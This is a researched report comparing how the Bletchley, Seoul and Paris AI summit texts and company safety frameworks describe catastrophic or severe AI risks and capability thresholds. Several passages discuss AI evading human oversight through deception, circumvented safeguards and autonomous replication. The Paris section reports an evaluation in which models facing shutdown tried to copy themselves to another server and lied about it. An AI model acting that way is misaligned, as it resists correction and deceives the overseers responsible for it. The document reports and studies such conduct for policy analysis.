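# "Serious, even catastrophic, harm": how the Bletchley Declaration and later AI summits have named the gravest risks

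## The Bletchley Declaration: how "catastrophic" entered the text and how it was received

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on artificial intelligence that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. The British government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, the estate outside London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The Declaration has no legal force. It is known mostly for one phrase, in which governments that agree on little else, China and the United States among them, accepted that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments have held three more summits since, each with a statement of its own:

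- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: 1–2 November 2023
- Seoul, South Korea: 2024
- Paris, France: 2025
- New Delhi, India: 2026

The original plan was more modest. The UK government's press release for the first day at Bletchley, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), announced a "mini virtual summit" that South Korea would co-host within six months and an in-person meeting in France a year after Bletchley.

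### From an extinction warning to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked governments to address misinformation and malicious use as well as the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence.

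Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced that the UK would hold a summit that autumn. He had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* paraphrased the experts' warning of the week before, saying that AI might "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons", and left out the word "extinction".

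Sunak brought the word "extinction" back on 26 October, a week before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society. According to the transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then turned to the loss of human control over a "super intelligence", which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and quoted the May statement in full. He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He was willing to use the word in public, as a quotation and with a reassurance, but it was not in the text he was asking other governments to sign.

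### Existential, catastrophic and severe

The summit texts and the arguments about them repeatedly use the adjectives "existential", "catastrophic" and "severe", and people often use them interchangeably. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, which humanity as a whole might well survive. An existential disaster would therefore also be a catastrophe, but most conceivable catastrophes would be far from existential. In Seoul, governments adopted the term "severe risk" and tied it to thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which a model needs adequate safeguards.

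The signatories at Bletchley used only "catastrophic" and did not define it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, shows how broad the term can be. Its examples of a catastrophe were more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. A cyber-attack that killed nobody could qualify on financial damage alone, and a million deaths would be about one in eight thousand people now alive. Under this definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations added no further safeguards. The breadth of the definition probably explains some of that high figure. The Declaration's wording allows this broad reading, but also a narrower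 one that covers only events threatening human survival.

British officials had been more exact in their papers before the summit. According to a passage of their discussion paper reproduced in *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, loss of control would count as a catastrophic risk only if AI systems gained, or people gave them, some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. The officials called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In a separate analysis with scenarios for 2030, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely.

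That judgement appeared again in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day's eight roundtables, which Britain issued as chair of the summit and expressly not as its own policy. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Its summary contains nearly the same sentence as the British analysis: current models pose no existential risk, but the evidence is insufficient to rule out that future ones could. It also raises a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. The summary of the next roundtable, on AI in society, uses "existential" in a different sense, describing AI already in use as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The Declaration, which the delegates' governments published the same day, does not contain the word.

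### The fourth paragraph

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs in its body. The first two are mainly about the benefits of AI. The third covers everyday risks, and in it the signatories affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The fourth contains everything the Declaration says about catastrophe.

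The Declaration places "particular safety risks" at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also covers some narrow AI, built for a specific purpose, whose capabilities could cause harm. It sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, and the word "today's" is ambiguous. The frontier now includes many ordinary products if "today's" means November 2023, when the strongest public model was GPT-4, but only the current leading models if it means the date of reading.

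The Bletchley Declaration then names two ways harm could arise, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. Alignment means whether a system does what people meant it to do, so the second phrase can cover anything from a program that misreads an instruction to one that permanently escapes human control. The signatories attribute both problems partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

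The Declaration then says that the governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify. These are names of fields, and they are milder than the language used around the summit. The Declaration mentions no weapons, although Sunak's speech and the chairs' summary on misuse both name chemical and biological weapons.

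Then comes the sentence that made the headlines:

> "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional"

According to the same sentence, this harm would stem from the models' "most significant capabilities". The word "potential" does not indicate how likely the harm is. "Even" puts catastrophe at the far end of a scale that starts with serious harm. "Deliberate or unintentional" matches the two routes just described, misuse and failures of control. The sentence does not specify who would be harmed, in what numbers, or how.

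In the closing sentence, the governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen "our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them", but they did not call the actions themselves urgent. Further down, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" and recognised that national approaches may differ. The declaration's strongest demands are on developers of unusually powerful systems. They have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about their plans.

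### What changed after the draft of 16 October

An earlier draft shows where the negotiators softened the wording. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg article, reported on a version dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to the countries attending. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The article contains only extracts from the draft, but several correspond to passages in the published text.

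| Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final text, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
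| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |

"Catastrophic" was already in the British draft, and it survived the negotiation. The word beside it changed from "significant" to "serious", which if anything makes the sentence a little stronger. Almost all the other changes weakened the text. "Dangerous" occurs four times in the draft extracts that Milligan and Deutsch printed but nowhere in the final text. The draft ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant frontier risks, whereas the final version drops the ranking and adds "may".

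The change to the clause on control matters most. In the draft, AI systems themselves might "seek" influence at the expense of human control. This briefly described how a catastrophe could happen, and many signatories of the extinction statement had worried about that scenario. The final text does not describe AI systems as seeking anything. The negotiators kept the size of the possible harm but removed most of the explanation, so governments could sign the new clause in good faith whether they took the idea of rogue AI seriously or regarded it as science fiction.

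No other draft appears to be public, and neither does any participant's account of who proposed which change. The little evidence available counts against the two obvious candidates, the European Commission and China. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the Commission wanted a process for international cooperation and a text in line with the EU's own AI legislation, including its attention to cyber-attacks and loss of control, which suggests it was not trying to play down loss of control. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in the preparations, travelled to Beijing for them and described his talks there in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. At the Beijing Academy of AI, he found people using much the same list of risks as Western safety researchers, including autonomous replication. But the academy's views may not reflect those of China's foreign ministry, and Clifford's account does not cover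 the drafting.

The British hosts, at least, seem not to have objected to the stronger adjective. Their press release of 1 November still refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" in a sentence that summarises the passage where the Declaration has "harmful". Officials may have preferred the old wording, or they may have written the release from an earlier version of the Declaration.

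### How people received it

Much of the praise was for the list of signatories. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, found it "tremendously heartening" that countries from Kenya to the United States to China had agreed on these priorities. He also approved of the weight the text puts on developers, and said the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. Australia's signature surprised some people more than China's did. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* recalled that Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia, had dismissed worries about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article only that June.

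Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He was not a neutral judge, because he had chaired one of the roundtables and his staff had advised the British government on the summit. He credited China, India and Brazil with signing a joint commitment to test advanced models before release, but the Declaration contains no such commitment. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a separate agreement between a Western subset of the governments and large American technology companies, and Cuéllar seems to have confused it with the Declaration.

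Clifford claimed less in his ChinaTalk interview. The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Bletchley had been the easy case, because getting countries to call a new technology important is not that hard, while agreeing on limits would be. Clifford thought that was fair, and the declaration indeed sets no limits. He said his team had always expected the global part of the summit to be "thin", and that the thicker cooperation was among Western countries. He still thought it was worth getting something in writing. He thought China felt well behind in AI in late 2023, partly because of American export controls, and that it might not have agreed to even this much a few months later.

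Some readers found the Declaration too weak. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, thought it a decent snapshot of what governments then understood, but with few firm commitments. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". Their own government had signed a text that said only "catastrophic". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people work on extinction risk, one commenter gave the wording a B+ and noted that it didn't mention an AI takeover or everyone dying. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* was harsher, calling the Declaration "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

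Other critics had the opposite complaint, that the gravest risks were crowding out the harms people already suffered. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' objections to the focus on "catastrophic but speculative risks" several days before anyone had seen the final text. Civil society groups also complained that the organisers had shut them out, as Meyer noted. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) contains the most developed version of the argument about present harms. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Trisha Ray, of the Atlantic Council, argued that debate since the release of ChatGPT had swung sharply towards existential or catastrophic risk, partly through the influence of American technology companies. They wanted more room for misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy. They also suggested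 why the summit had gone this way: "nebulous long-term risks" may be easier for 27 countries to unite around than disputes that divide them now. This fits the history of the draft, because the clause on control became vaguer before it was signed.

Their criticism applies better to the agenda than to the Declaration itself, which has a full paragraph on present harms. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reports that Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the Declaration's attention to disinformation, which he considered "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". Cuéllar reports that some delegates urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while they dealt with catastrophic risks that could seem more abstract, though few of those present denied that both mattered.

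Newspapers tended to use stronger language than governments had agreed on. In the *Guardian*, Stacey and Milmo's *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk* (2023) reported that the UK, US, EU and China had agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The reporters added the words "to humanity", which make the sentence sound like a warning about human survival, while "a potentially catastrophic risk" alone could refer to a very bad cyber-attack. The headline of Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) had the countries signing a "Declaration Of AI's Danger", restoring the one word that the negotiators had removed throughout.

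### A rule for counting

The word counts used to compare the Declaration with later summit texts cover only the body of each text, leaving out the title, the list of signatories and any notes beneath it. Plurals and compounds are included, so "risks" and "risk-based" both count as "risk", but "safe" does not count as "safety".

By this rule, the Bletchley text contains "risk" 18 times, "safety" 12 times and "catastrophic" once. It does not contain "severe", "existential", "extinction" or "dangerous". One use of "safety" is in the phrase "AI Safety Summits", and the title would have added another. The count leaves out titles because the host chooses the name of a summit, while the signatories have to agree on the body.

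## The Seoul summit: from "catastrophic harm" to thresholds for "severe risks"

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. None of its three main texts contains the word "catastrophic". The ministers who met on the second day wrote about "severe risks" instead. Unlike the Bletchley signatories, they gave examples of such risks and sketched a test for recognising them.

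### Who signed what

Both government texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The companies' text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI policy documents. The counts below follow the rule used for Bletchley and also exclude section headings and the annex to the leaders' declaration.

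| Text | Signatories | "severe" | "catastrophic" | "risk" | "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 0 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | 3 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 8 | 0 | 22 | 20 |

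The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals and mentioned only a "broad range of risks". In an annex, they declared their intention to build a network of AI safety institutes. They did not endorse the term "severe risk", but their ministers did a day later, as part of a larger group.

China was not among the signatories, although its officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. British officials gave no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley text, are missing from the list too, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China did sign the statement of the next summit, in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the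 companies' commitments in Seoul, which contained language about severe risks that its government had not accepted.

### What makes a risk severe

In paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement, the ministers accepted that governments had a role in managing the risks of frontier AI and in promoting outside evaluations of models that "could pose severe risks". They also agreed to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a risk "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

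To apply this test, an evaluator starts from a capability, such as giving expert help with laboratory work. The evaluator then looks at the context, including who can use the model, what larger system it belongs to and how easily an attacker could get round its safeguards, and asks what could happen if the developer did nothing to reduce the danger. If that outcome would cross the threshold, the risk is severe. Because the test assesses risk without mitigations, a developer can find that a model has crossed the threshold and still release it if safeguards bring the risk back down.

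In paragraph 1.3, the ministers give their first example of where severe risks could come from, a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned weapons. The ministers did not explain how much help is meaningful. They also left out help to states, and instead mentioned the treaties that already bind states.

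In paragraph 1.4, the ministers gave the example of a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They listed ways of doing so, including circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies and alters itself without human approval. This restores, in more concrete terms, an idea that the Bletchley negotiators had removed from the British draft, that AI systems might "seek" influence. "Propensity" has much of the same meaning as "seek", since it refers to what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. There is no public evidence that China's absence from the list of signatories explains the change, and Matt Clifford had heard the same worry about replication in Beijing. The ministers added, however, that governments needed more data on the risks from highly agentic systems, which act with little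 supervision.

The ministers returned to thresholds near the end, in paragraph W3. They planned to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This was a loose promise. The British press release made it sound firmer, reporting that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not used the word "shared" in that paragraph.

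### "Intolerable": what the companies promised

The companies made more definite commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the French summit, setting out the thresholds at which such risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They were to take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing and deploying it only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, it agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

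In the press release, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe". In theory, a company could then show that its limit was no higher than the one governments had agreed. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they published their reasons.

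An Effective Altruism Forum contributor wrote in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that they thought this was close to the best promise one could hope for, short of every company adopting a specific policy. The contributor also complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing safety policies contained or whether companies followed them.

### The test in use: the releases of 2025

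A year later, several developers had to apply this reasoning to models they wanted to sell. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a company could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and released the model with added safeguards.

For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes this wording from Anthropic's policy. The tests did not definitively show that Opus 4 had this ability, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would. The model was a product for general sale, which novices could use as easily as experts. Some experts think a novice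 would still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out the procedures, so a model's knowledge alone is not enough to determine how dangerous it is.

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold. In May 2025, before releasing the model, it activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers (programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content). OpenAI took what it called a "precautionary approach" to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking. It activated the safeguards for its "High" level of capability for the first time, without definitive evidence that the models had reached that level. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added mitigations.

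In these cases the developer itself wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted an unclear result, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

In a note to their Seoul commitments, the companies wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Anthropic (2026) admitted, when explaining a revision of its policy, that this had proved much harder than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies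 finish.

### A milder word or a more usable one?

The change of wording in Seoul can be read as a retreat by the governments, because "severe" is weaker than "catastrophic". A chemical attack that killed thirty people would fit the ministers' first example of a severe risk, but it would not be a catastrophe by most definitions. Someone who had wanted the summits to move from "catastrophic" towards "existential" would see this as a move in the opposite direction.

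Companies have not consistently used "severe" as a milder word than "catastrophic". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 developers. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. By the examples in MIT's expert survey, that much financial damage would count as a catastrophe, though that number of deaths would not. xAI sets its threshold for misuse far lower, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. Meta's framework addresses much the same dangers as the others but calls them "catastrophic outcomes".

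The other reading, that "severe" is a more usable word, fits the events of 2025 better. The Bletchley Declaration gave no way to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Specifying a capability, a threshold and a duty at least provided a procedure for deciding, and companies spent money as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of this kind before Seoul, so the summit mainly spread an existing method.

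Still, the ministers' test is circular, because it defines a severe risk as one above the threshold and the threshold as the point where a risk becomes severe. The ministers gave no number of deaths, sum of money or probability, and the companies have mostly not supplied such figures either. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability.

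The test has also worked better for weapons than for evasion of oversight, an idea that ministers restored to the text but that has had much less effect on company policy. METR found that biological weapons, cyber-attacks and automated AI research were among the most common concerns in the frameworks, but only some developers covered autonomous replication or deception by the model. Google DeepMind included misalignment, but called its thresholds for it exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication, arguing that the research on them was immature. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for processes to show that a model is safe from loss of control was 6%.

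### What became of the promises

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported on 19 February 2025, just after the Paris summit, that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise by the deadline. The record then improved, with 12 companies publishing or updating frameworks during 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. Four more companies had joined the original 16, making 20 signatories.

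That left eight signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that they included all three from China: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* are Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

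Not every published framework did what the commitments asked. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks. Its table shows that only six developers set conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They thought low scores might be natural in such a young field, but calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its competitors' best practice on every point.

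On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original policy with one that weakened its promise to stop. The original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and the company now publishes regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

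Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. But that text allows for changes in how a company keeps risks below its thresholds, and has no exception for competitors' actions, so the new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and that several of the index's reviewers share its worries. The index also lists Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories that still had no published framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can add the safety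 controls they need. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Anthropic's explanation partly concerns the other promise made in Seoul. The company had hoped that governments would join in when capability thresholds were reached, but it found that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. The record on thresholds supports this. No joint proposal of the kind described in paragraph W3 appears to be public, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

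Some governments have since acted separately. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "measurable" risk tiers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk", though the ministers in Seoul did not use the word "catastrophic". Developers that break their own frameworks face fines of up to $1 million under the law. Both the code and the law let developers decide where to set the threshold. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, using an export-control directive and citing national security.

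## The Paris and New Delhi summits: from "safety" to "action" and "impact"

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit, but the French government called this one the AI Action Summit. India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later and called it the AI Impact Summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi statement contains "catastrophic" or "severe", and the word "risk" appears only once, in the Paris statement.

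### Why France wanted a summit on "action"

France explained its plans to the other EU governments in a November 2024 note, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). French officials wrote that the goal was to "act and deliver" public goods, such as open-source tools against cyber-attacks, studies of AI's effect on work and common ways to measure its environmental impact. The risks they listed were misinformation, discrimination, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a wider digital divide, but not loss of control.

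The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets out the organisers' case most fully. They argued that a few private companies were making most of the progress in AI, which endangered the sovereignty of countries without such companies. Only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. According to the forecasts they cited, the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. AI was already changing jobs, while scarce data and scattered projects were holding back useful work on problems such as cancer. The organisers proposed a global platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to track AI's effects on work, and new standards and investment to reduce AI's energy use.

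They also wanted more countries to take part. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, whereas France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thought the larger number made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. President Macron announced more than €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

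Safety was still in the plan, under "trust in AI", one of five themes. The press kit promised work on "the serious risks that could result from malicious use" and a review of the companies' earlier commitments. Little of this reached the main programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Paris summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

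### What Anne Bouverot said

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, led the preparations for the Paris summit. She has a doctorate in AI and had co-chaired France's AI commission, which called existential risks hypothetical in its report. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) advised France to do more than reject the current framing of the risks, since public and expert opinion both favored caution. It also noted that the EU's AI Act, which applies in France, was set to regulate misuse and loss of control.

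*Leaked*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and asserted that there was "no evidence" for them. Her remarks, in an interview shortly before the summit, were narrower. When she said "There's no evidence of that risk today," she was referring to an AI system escaping human control. She used the phrase "a bit of a science fiction moment" to describe late 2023, when Britain held its summit at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT. None of her quoted remarks were about terrorists using AI to build weapons, the other main danger discussed at Bletchley.

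Even this narrower claim of "no evidence" was too strong. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had put several models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1, tried to copy themselves to a new server and sometimes lied about it when questioned. The experiment was evidence of what the ministers in Seoul had called a "propensity" to evade oversight, though it did not show that a model could escape, because the scenario was artificial and the attempts failed. Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to take precautions against loss of control before scientists agreed on how likely it was, while Bouverot preferred to work from "whatever level of consensus is reached".

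### The Paris statement and its drafts

The final text is the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". In the copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), the body contains "risk" once and "safety" four times (once in the name of the Bletchley summit), but does not contain "harm".

The Paris statement names only one risk, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". It does not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out only days earlier. It commends the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there".

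Transformer published a complete draft dated 30 January that matches the final text almost word for word. The final text fills in the number of countries and spells out an abbreviation, but the paragraph on safety is identical. That paragraph is also the same in the version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). One sentence on governance is different in that version, so somebody was still editing the text that week.

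The safety language had become weaker before the end of January. Frank Hersey, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) that a mid-December draft foresaw a global forum on AI governance, which would draw on the work of the network of AI safety institutes. After the summit, his article *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quoted an early version in which the signatories "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress" on the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. By 30 January, the signatories merely noted those commitments, and the text no longer mentioned the network of institutes.

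It is not publicly known who asked for these changes. EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received a "final version" on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the wording on safety was settled a week before US Vice-President JD Vance spoke in Paris. The Trump administration took office on 20 January and could have lobbied for changes before the final version. But France did not need persuading, since Carnegie had described its resistance to the emphasis on extreme risks months before the American election.

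### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Vance told the other leaders on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised European rules on online content and data protection, and said that AI must remain free from ideological bias. The *Times* article *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that the United States had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It also quotes Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, who welcomed the speech as the most forceful she had heard from a leader on the opportunities of AI.

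Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately explain its refusal. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the *Financial Times* that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The refusal was no surprise. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, had told Transformer after reading the January draft that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

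Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that *The Times* had reported an American condition that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, repeated this as fact without a source. The drafts support it only in part. The final statement refers twice to the UN General Assembly and has a passage on energy and the environment, so if Washington made those two demands, France rejected them. Existential risk was already missing from the January draft, and the Bletchley signatories had not used the term either. The Americans may have asked France to leave it out, but nothing suggests that France had planned to include it.

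Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

The complaint about security had some basis, because "security" does not appear in the Paris statement. Three days later the government put the word into the name of its own institute. But the spokesperson gave no example of what the statement should have included. A person close to the government told the *Financial Times* that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it was too vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it hard to pinpoint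 what the government disagreed with.

### A setback or a correction?

Andrea Miotti, the director of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, called the January draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Bradley thought it contained nothing "except for platitudes". The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, CSIS reported. After the summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". Besides safety, he wanted future summits to discuss how democracies could keep their lead in AI and how economies would cope with the technology.

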